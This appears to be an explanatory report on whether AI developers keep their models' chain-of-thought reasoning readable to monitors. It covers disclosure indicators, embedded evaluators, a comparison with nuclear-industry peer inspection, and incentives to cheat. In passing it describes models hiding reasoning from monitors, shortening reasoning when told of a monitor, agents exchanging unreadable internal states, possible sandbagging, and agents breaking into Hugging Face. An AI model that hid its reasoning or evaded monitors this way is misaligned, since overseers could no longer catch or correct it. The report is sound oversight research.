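The measure separates small changes from large ones. Running every layer of the largest Gemma 3 model twice would raise its maximum depth to about 23,000 operations. If the model instead fed its internal state back a thousand times before writing anything, the depth could exceed 11 million.

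Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of the depth of some openly available model, measuring both the same way. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 would have been much more useful in this form, because anyone can inspect an open model.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only for research. An unreadable design is easier to abandon before the company has built a product on it. Redwood Research wants to know both the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of the models that a company's staff use most.

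Outside evaluators would verify the figures, and they might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks evaluators could interview employees and let them report false figures confidentially. This is a weaker check than taking a second reading from a chimney. But many engineers would know if a company said a model's layers ran twice when they ran four times, and only one of them would need to disclose it.

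Depth measures a model's opportunity to hide reasoning, which the model may not use. The measure can also miss communication between agents. If several agents share internal numbers instead of messages, they may exchange information that nobody can read while the total depth rises only slightly. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate this way.

It also proposes comparing what a model can do without written reasoning with what it can do overall. Better models usually improve at both. If a new design greatly improves performance without written reasoning but barely changes overall performance, it has probably moved reasoning out of the written text. This comparison measures what a model can do rather than what its design might allow, and it would have helped interpret Astra's sudden improvement at mathematics without written reasoning.

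Redwood Research proposes adding stress tests, in which researchers try to get a model to misbehave without revealing it in the text it writes. They would start by simply asking the model to do this and go as far as training it to, in case it was deliberately doing badly. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

### Five indicators and three developers

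Opaque serial depth addresses only one way monitoring can fail. According to Davies and Bearman, monitoring works only if five conditions all hold. The model must write out its reasoning on hard tasks, people must be able to read it, and the text must reflect what the model actually computed. A monitor must also catch harmful behavior, and reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions would.

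Davies and Bearman scored 21 things that developers could disclose, giving each a score from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a maximum of 25: how informative the disclosure would be, whether there was a good way to measure it, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely they were to agree to publish it. They then chose the best option for each condition, because the five highest scores overall could have left some conditions uncovered.

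Access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders scored highest, with 22 points. It was paired with details of the model's design, even though those scored only 17, because a model can write a chain of thought while doing much of its reasoning elsewhere. For readability, a direct rating of how easily a person can follow the text tied at 18 points with a measure of how much the model writes. The rating was chosen because it is the more direct sign.

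The indicator for the third condition, faithfulness, combines several tests because the text can be misleading in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, so researchers can plant a hint and check whether the model mentions using it in its reasoning. The model may also do a calculation that the text doesn't describe, so researchers alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Information could also be hidden in the exact wording, in which case the model should do worse when someone rewords the text.

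The last two indicators are the share of harmful behavior the monitor misses, which scored 19, and uplift, which scored 16. Uplift is how much detection improves when a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

The scores are rough. Davies and Bearman defined only the top and bottom of each scale, and the ratings come from them and the first version's authors, though they consulted about ten researchers. A difference of one or two points means little. The reason access to the raw text comes first doesn't depend on exact scores.

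They then examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. The table shows their marks and some of the supporting details.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and design details | Partial. Shared raw reasoning in a METR pilot | Partial. Shared raw reasoning in the pilot and says it would generally seek to share relevant design details | Partial. Shared raw reasoning in the pilot and says it may grant further access |
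| Readability | Partial. Reports examples and measurements | Partial. Also reports scores like those Davies and Bearman propose |
| Faithfulness | Partial. Runs its own tests | Partial. Publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning | Partial. Publishes separate research but no regular results in its safety reports |
| Detection | Partial. Tests ordinary and adversarial conditions | Partial. Tests several adversarial conditions | Partial. Tests include an internal codebase |
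| Uplift | Full | Full | Full |

Every company earned full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. OpenAI was the first to report uplift with a regular model release, GPT-5.4 Thinking. But full marks don't mean the companies' figures are comparable.

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, since at least one developer has reported something on each. That may be too optimistic about model design, the part companies most want to keep secret. Davies and Bearman themselves rated the likelihood that developers would publish design details at only 2 out of 5.

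Their study also relied on what the companies chose to publish, so they could identify what was missing but not check whether the published numbers were right. They recommend repeating it from the inside, using evaluators within the companies or an independent verification organization.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone furthest in inviting outside scrutiny. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. They could therefore check whether a company was grading its models' reasoning, which no published score can establish.

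Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first partner that Anthropic announced. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio, another outside group, is evaluating Anthropic's models and that the company is talking to others, including Hugging Face.

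Other developers have allowed more limited access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. By contrast, METR had no right to share the findings of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude with outsiders. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* argues against calling this work an audit, partly because there was no formal expectation that it would affect whether the companies released the models.

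#### Can invited evaluators be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be one because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges connections of a kind that might require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

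METR's published work counts against part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

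The evaluator that wrote those reports does not just tell its host what it wants to hear. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company can leave a veto unused until a review threatens an important launch. The review also predated METR's embedded access and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

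#### Who pays them

Anthropic pays Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Donations fund METR, but it accepts access and free computing credits from developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic.

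METR doesn't charge developers for its work, but it still depends on them to give it access. Under the White House timetable, each company hires its own auditor, so the conflict of interest remains there too. In both cases the company chooses its evaluator, as the plants in Gujarat did.

AI developers could copy most of the Gujarat reforms. They could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators and pay them from that fund, though the assignment could hardly be random with so few qualified groups. A different group could then repeat a fifth of the tests.

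Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to copy, because nobody can check their reports against a model's true intentions. Redwood Research describes exercises in which researchers build a model with a known fault and ask auditors to find it. To get around the problem, a funding body could mix such models in with ordinary assignments and pay evaluators partly by how many of the known faults they found.

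#### What the public gets to see

Embedded evaluators can see trade secrets that their readers usually can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

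That assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, but a report on readable reasoning would face a similar problem. An evaluator might conclude that a new design had made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but be unable to explain why without describing the design. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share design information with evaluators when a risk assessment needs it, though it warns that such information could easily leak. Readers could still examine a published depth figure even if the company redacted the rest.

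Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge the scientific arguments for themselves. Publishing would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, and help competitors learn safety methods from one another when social and legal obstacles make it hard to exchange details privately.

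#### Too little time and too little to check

Even a fairly narrow question can take outside assessors a long time to answer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of research speed took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The UK AI Security Institute also ran short of time with Astra.

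Davies and Bearman want new figures every quarter or with every model release. A few small evaluation groups can't carry out an eleven-week study that often for every leading developer. Much of the routine measurement would have to run automatically, leaving the evaluators to repeat a sample of it and investigate surprising results. The nuclear industry had the same shortage of qualified outsiders and relied on inspectors from other plants.

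Cotra objects that companies' claims about risk are still too vague to audit. She would rather outsiders investigate the important questions themselves, by forming hypotheses and gathering new evidence, than judge whether the companies' arguments are right.

Her objection is weaker for a narrow promise about readable reasoning. An auditor can already check whether a company reported a score, whether its software graded the chain of thought, and whether a monitor catches a planted fault. An auditor can't yet certify that a model with good scores is safe. Developers could start with those checks while researchers work on how to certify safety.

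Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Amodei now wants a federal law to require such evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists evaluators with "employee-like access" among the five elements Amodei considers the minimum for such a law. The law would prevent a developer from removing its evaluators after an unfavorable report, but the developer might still be able to redact their evidence unless the law also limited redactions.

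## When companies share one reputation

Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators, whereas US nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and the chief executives of the whole industry hear the grades. The companies accept this because an accident at any one plant could seriously damage them all.

### How one company's accident hurts the rest

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this situation a reputation commons in 2002. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody controls, such as a fishing ground, where a boat that takes too many fish leaves fewer for the rest. Similarly, when one company has a bad accident, it reduces public trust in the others too.

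Barnett and King describe two ways this happens. Sometimes outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, and sometimes they find it easier to penalize everyone. For example, the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Activists may also pick a famous target more or less arbitrarily. Nike and Starbucks faced protests over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions were no worse there than at their rivals' suppliers.

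Companies often don't profit from a direct competitor's disaster. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls in which General Motors lost more market value from a Ford or Chrysler recall than the company that made the faulty cars did.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police one another, but each would prefer that the others did the work. A crisis often gets them started because it makes the common danger obvious. They also need to be able to agree on rules, see which companies break them and act against those that do. A careful company can instead prove that it is safer than the rest, but this protects only that company, and only if outsiders can check the proof.

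### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its founding chairman said that each company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the changes that followed. The companies had another reason to act. According to the National Academies, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering stricter rules at the time.

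The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO's inspections at the time. A team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its findings. It also watched the plant's staff handle exercises in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes.

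The companies pay for all this, but they can't choose a lenient inspector or bargain over the fee, so INPO's inspectors don't face the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution auditors. Each company contributes according to how many reactors it owns. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors. INPO paid its staff as well as the industry did, so it could keep people who understood the plants.

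#### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives (26 at the time of the oil spill report) in a private room and reveals every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the process gets the top of the industry "focused on the poor performer". Other companies may lend staff to help that plant.

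The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charges less to insure plants with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its coverage. No company had tried leaving when the oil spill commission reported.

INPO has no legal authority, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. The NRC, however, can fine a company or close its plant. INPO doesn't publish its grades, but it meets the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also stations its own inspectors at the plants. According to GAO, these inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations and make sure the company had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in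 them.

### Peach Bottom

The early history of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant shows how little peer pressure can achieve against managers who ignore it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out this history in a January 1988 letter to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted that management's response to the problems had been inadequate (Austin, 1988).

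INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives in person. A year later, INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", sent a team back to check on progress, and met privately with both executives, who were defensive. Some things improved, and in late 1986 INPO raised the grade to a 4.

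Around that time, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room staff more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty. They complained to management, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987. People interviewed later described video games, paper ball fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

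INPO had correctly identified the bad management but had not managed to change it in more than two years. The plant kept running for over a year after receiving the lowest grade, though the oil spill commission later wrote that this grade triggers a shutdown. The link to insurance didn't solve the problem either, even though the company had told INPO in November 1984 to send the insurer every evaluation of its reactors.

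#### How the pressure finally worked

After the shutdown, the company blamed the operators. At first it refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, and it gave in only after Pate insisted. In September 1987, INPO again gave the plant its lowest grade.

Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said the company's senior management bore overall responsibility. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had been held to account. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC.

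Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29. He resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. By the time the NRC held a hearing on restarting the plant, the company also had a new chief executive. That September, the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine against the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

Pate's letter was unusually harsh, but he had sent harsh letters before. This time the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's approval to reopen it, so the directors could no longer treat INPO's opinion as mere advice. The closure also depended on whistleblowers reporting to the government, which had the power to order it.

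### Are reactors safer because of INPO?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. An industry presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to zero, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Electricity output rose from 63% to 91% of what the plant could have produced running constantly at full power.

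It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every US nuclear company belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care in the chemical industry. The NRC was also changing how it regulated. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after Three Mile Island, and they describe the safety efforts of that period as led by the NRC. Companies also had a commercial motive, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

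The industry doesn't give INPO all the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, also credits the NRC and a newer approach that directs resources to the most serious risks. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says in his slides that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO may also have weakened the regulator it depended on. GAO reports that the NRC cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was carrying out similar ones. Around 1990, the NRC also decided about a dozen times in two years not to send plants a safety notice, because INPO had already warned them. The plants lost little, but the public could not see INPO's warnings as it could the NRC's notices. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. POGO's more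 critical *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

### What an accident did to other companies' shares

The best measurements of a shared reputation come from the chemical industry. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 and followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. They left out the Bhopal disaster, accidents that hurt nobody, and accidents that coincided with other important news about the company.

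Share prices move every day for many reasons, so they first estimated how each share normally moved with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is:

AR = R − (a + bM)

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and a and b describe the usual relationship between the two over roughly the previous year of trading. If a is 0 and b is 1, a share that falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of −1.5%. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns for the five days after each accident.

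The company responsible lost about 1.4% of its value after an average accident, which injured three or four employees, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Other companies in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.3% per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount afterward.

These percentages are small, but they apply to many companies at once. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has an accident and loses 1.4%, or $70 million, while other companies with a combined value of $95 billion lose 1.1%, or more than $1 billion. Together, the other companies would have been willing to pay far more than the responsible company to prevent the accident.

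Barnett and King then asked who benefited from Responsible Care. After it began, an accident at a member company did less damage to other companies, whether or not they were members. Joining gave a company no extra protection against accidents elsewhere. Members were therefore paying for something that non-members got free, and Barnett and King could not fully explain why members kept paying.

### Protecting a reputation without earning it

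Responsible Care probably influenced public opinion by keeping people informed. Under its first code, companies were to explain their risks to their neighbors and prepare for emergencies with them. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the trade body spent millions on advertising. People who already knew that a plant handled dangerous chemicals would learn less from a small accident there, so it would alarm them less. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, but they tested whether people were forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it.

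Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says the program raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. This doesn't require a company to behave better, and members were cutting their toxic emissions no faster than non-members at the time.

The program does seem to have prevented accidents, so neighbors who worried mainly about explosions may have been right to feel reassured. But without outside checks, they had no way to know this. INPO, by contrast, inspected plants thoroughly and told the public almost nothing about the results.

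An AI developer could copy the chemical companies by publishing examples of its models' reasoning, inviting journalists to watch its monitors at work and explaining in advance that monitoring sometimes fails. The next incident would then cause less alarm.

### Would AI developers police one another?

AI developers have one advantage over the nuclear companies, which is that fewer of them have to agree. Six companies signed September's White House accord, while INPO had to satisfy 26 chief executives. But such a small group leaves out other developers that could cause an accident.

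Competition is a much bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most US electric companies had a regional monopoly, so a plant in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Illinois to train its operators better. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training runs would learn things that Google could use. Once developers had a common test of monitorability, they could avoid this problem by having independent inspectors carry out the inspections and tell rival chief executives only the grades.

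The nuclear companies also had a common regulator that could take away their permission to operate. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists this need for permission among the similarities between the nuclear and oil industries that might let INPO's model work for oil companies. AI developers in the United States don't need a license to train or release a model. The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen when companies police themselves and binding regulation doesn't back it up. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, and four years later the agency's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities, the same kind of company that joined INPO, managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after political opposition had blocked regulation. In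 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

It is also unclear whether one accident could stop the whole AI industry. When Barnett and King wrote in 2008, US regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. But AI developers kept releasing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI launched Astra within about a week of when two outside investigations into the attack were published.

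A worse accident might have a different effect. AI customers can tell OpenAI from Anthropic more easily than most people could tell one chemical company from another, so the leading developers may not strictly share a reputation, but they could still be punished for each other's accidents. If Congress passed a law after an accident at OpenAI, it would presumably apply to Anthropic and Google too, just as the cleanup fee applied to chemical companies that had never used the dumps. This gives each developer a reason to care about the others' monitoring, though a weak one while such a law looks unlikely.

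### The reaction to Astra

In September 2026 the AI industry had a small test of whether public pressure could protect readable reasoning. On September 1, The Information reported on Astra's recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, then wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* He had just led Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said that losing the agents' written reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation.

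Astra still writes out much of its reasoning, so people who took the report to mean that it reasoned entirely in internal numbers were more alarmed than they needed to be. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 reassured some of them.

The correction addressed the design, but much of the worry remained. Greenblatt had guessed from the start that OpenAI was using only a limited amount of the technique, and he mainly feared that it would use more later. Two days after the report, OpenAI confirmed in its system card that Astra was substantially harder to monitor. The critics were right about that, even if OpenAI is right that the new design was not the main reason.

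The size of the reaction fits research that Barnett and King cite on how people judge risk. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little public alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small incident at a nuclear waste site can cause far more alarm because people see it as a sign of worse to come. Few people outside the leading companies know how a frontier model works, so even a modest change in its design can look like the start of a disaster, whether or not it is one.

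#### OpenAI released it anyway

The dispute reached Congress when Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what the senator's office described as "alarming new AI model claims" and urged an assessment of the risks. Davies and Bearman cite this as evidence that reduced monitorability can hurt a company's reputation. But they suggest that such pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability, because OpenAI released the model anyway.

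They are probably right, though the release is a weak test. It came only two days after the first report, and a company is unlikely to cancel a major product that quickly over a disputed news story. OpenAI's next release will be better evidence, because by then the company will have had months to consider the criticism and to say what its limit on further losses is.

#### Who took the blame

Most of the criticism fell on OpenAI. The news report was about its model, the researchers named the company, and Van Hollen addressed its chief executive. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also found some of their newest models harder to monitor, but the September dispute was not about them. Several people nevertheless called for a commitment from all the leading developers.

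If critics keep blaming one company at a time, rivals might even gain customers from that company's troubles. Barnett and King's method could show whether this happens, but it requires share prices, and OpenAI has no publicly traded shares. Google's parent company does, but it earns so much from advertising that a dispute over chains of thought would barely affect its share price.

#### Did honesty pay?

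Other developers can draw mixed lessons about honesty from OpenAI's experience. Pachocki's figure calmed some critics within hours, and OpenAI might have had much less trouble if it had published the figure before the leak.

The system card then gave critics better material than the leak had. Gizmodo used it to report that just telling Astra about a monitor could make the model shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promoted the launch as a first real glimpse of artificial general intelligence without mentioning that the model was harder to monitor. A rival could conclude that it would be safer to do less of this testing and more advertising.

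People are suspicious of even sincere warnings from AI companies. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the companies "lousy messengers on AI safety" but thought it would be foolish to ignore them. OpenAI was asking the public to worry about a trend while selling the model that showed it.

INPO avoids some of this problem by keeping its grades private. A plant manager can admit a mistake without it appearing in the newspaper, and INPO removes the plant's name before sharing the lesson. AI developers could share their monitoring failures this way, and might be franker with each other than they are in public. But Peach Bottom's managers heard INPO's criticism in private for more than two years, and lost control of the situation only when the engineers went to the NRC. An American AI engineer with a similar complaint has no regulator that could shut the model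 down.

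## What readable reasoning costs, and who gains by dropping it

How closely anyone needs to watch AI developers depends on what they could gain by letting their models' reasoning become unreadable. The monitorability tax is what developers give up to keep it readable. Part of the tax shows up in their bills, because written reasoning and the monitors that read it take computing power and time. The rest is harder to see, because it consists of better models that developers could have built with a less readable design.

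Delaney and colleagues think a voluntary agreement might be enough if this tax is small, but they fear that designs that don't reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. If the saving is large, a government would have to make cheating less profitable, for instance by fining developers that cheat or refusing to buy their models. But a national law could leave a country's own developers behind foreign rivals that don't keep their models' reasoning readable, and then only an international agreement would help.

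### What is known about the size of the tax

The clearest measurements cover only the cost of long reasoning. Developers can save money by compressing a model's reasoning, which means training it to reach its answers in fewer tokens, but the shorter text may leave out steps that a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compressed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the necessary reasoning and on whether a person could follow it. On a set of difficult science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

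The researchers then trained the compressed model to be monitorable again. On the science questions, it regained 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which was not part of this training, it regained only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. The tradeoff between monitorability and token savings therefore varied a lot by subject.

Much less is known about what a developer loses by avoiding recurrent depth or opaque reasoning. A 2025 paper on the Ouro models, which pass the same input through their layers several times, reported that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Most of the saving is in memory, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion.

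These models are tiny compared with the ones leading developers sell, and no comparable figure exists for a frontier model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed Astra's reported design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's improvement came from repeated layers. A fair test would train two frontier models on the same data with the same amount of computing, one with repeated layers and one without. Only a few companies could afford that, and any that found a large gain would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

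This ignorance may be helping developers keep their promises for now. A developer that doesn't know whether an unreadable design would give it an advantage has less reason to risk its reputation on one. If a rival publishes an unreadable design that clearly works, developers will no longer have that reason to hold back.

### How long a cheat could go unnoticed

The example of four developers showed that a promise is easier to keep when other developers notice a breach quickly. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how much the size of the tax matters.

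Suppose a developer earns 10 per quarter while every company keeps its models readable. If it secretly switches to an unreadable design, it earns 13. After k quarters the other companies find out and switch too, and from then on the developer earns only 6, because its advantage is gone, customers trust the whole industry less, and it has lost a good way to find its own models' faults.

Cheating therefore gains the developer 3 in each quarter before discovery and costs it 4 in each quarter afterward. Let d again be the weight it gives to later earnings, this time from one quarter to the next. The first k quarters then carry a share of 1 − dᵏ of the total weight, and all the later quarters together carry dᵏ. The developer does at least as well by keeping its promise if:

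dᵏ(10 − 6) ≥ (1 − dᵏ)(13 − 10)

This simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 3/7. If d is 0.9, the promise holds as long as the others would discover a breach within about eight quarters. If d is 0.8, they would have to discover it in less than four.

If the unreadable design is much better, so that a cheat earns 18 instead of 13, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 8/12 and the time limits shrink by more than half. They also shrink if the cheat keeps part of its lead after the others have followed. The table shows the longest delay, in quarters, at which keeping the promise still earns at least as much as breaking it.

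| Invented earnings per quarter | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 while cheating, 6 afterward | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 18 while cheating, 6 afterward | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 13 while cheating, 8 afterward | 4.8 | 2.3 |

With a d of 0.9 per quarter, earnings a year away count for 66% as much as earnings today, and with a d of 0.8 they count for 41%. Few companies would discount next year's profits that heavily for financial reasons alone. But d is also lower if the arrangement may end soon anyway, because a law replaces it or one company gets far ahead of the others.

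Eight quarters is a long time to hide a breach in an industry that leaks this much. The Information reported on Astra's design before the model was released, although outsiders don't know how long OpenAI had been working on it. If the tax is small, then, leaks might be enough to hold developers to their promises. If the tax is large and companies are impatient, other developers would have to discover a breach within one quarter, which would probably take regular outside checks on model design.

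The example counts only developers' earnings, so a failed promise may look like a minor loss even if an unreadable model later causes a disaster. It treats cheating as all or nothing, although a developer could add depth gradually. It also gives every company the same earnings. A struggling developer that earns 5 while everyone keeps the promise, and would earn 6 after everyone drops it, has no reason to fear the agreement's collapse. Companies that are behind may therefore have the most to gain from unreadable reasoning.

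The example also leaves out what could happen if the agreement collapsed after years of restraint. Developers might then apply far more computing power to the forbidden design than they had available when they signed, and models could suddenly become more capable and less readable. This is a reason to prefer an agreement that can last over one that only delays the design by a few years, though the delay would also give researchers time to find other ways of monitoring.

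The most doubtful assumption is that a breach is easy to recognize. The other companies would usually see only that a rival's monitorability scores had fallen, which can happen even when the rival has kept its promise.

### Better models need to write less

OpenAI's November 2026 study followed monitorability through the stages of building a model. Its results suggest that some of the decline comes from the most ordinary part of the work, which is teaching a model to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

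exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after this first stage were better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

One likely reason models can calculate without writing down the steps is that human writing often leaves them out. A textbook may print a multiplication followed directly by its answer. To predict that answer reliably, a model has to do the multiplication internally, so training it to predict such passages also improves its ability to calculate this way.

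*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with how much a model can do without written reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so a correlation across models can't prove that lower perplexity is the cause. Still, draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. If the link is as reliable as it looks, a developer could estimate, before a new model finishes training, how much it will be able to do without written reasoning.

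OpenAI's study measured how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. It did not measure how often a monitor would miss real misbehavior. Pachocki, Carroll and Korbak, who co-wrote it, have called for limits or commitments on monitorability, so readers might expect them to look for bad news. But the study's conclusion is also awkward for OpenAI.

#### The mixed evidence on reinforcement learning

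The effect of later training is less clear. In OpenAI's March tests, larger models had more control over their reasoning, and later training reduced that control. In Astra, however, control rose during reinforcement learning.

Other research found that reinforcement learning could make reasoning more useful to monitors. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined training that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Monitorability sometimes improved early in this training, although it was not a goal. The study links the improvement to models settling on a narrower set of reasoning patterns, but it also depended heavily on varied training data and tasks that involved following instructions. Very hard tasks brought almost no improvement, and allowing longer texts during training could reduce the benefit even when it made the model perform better.

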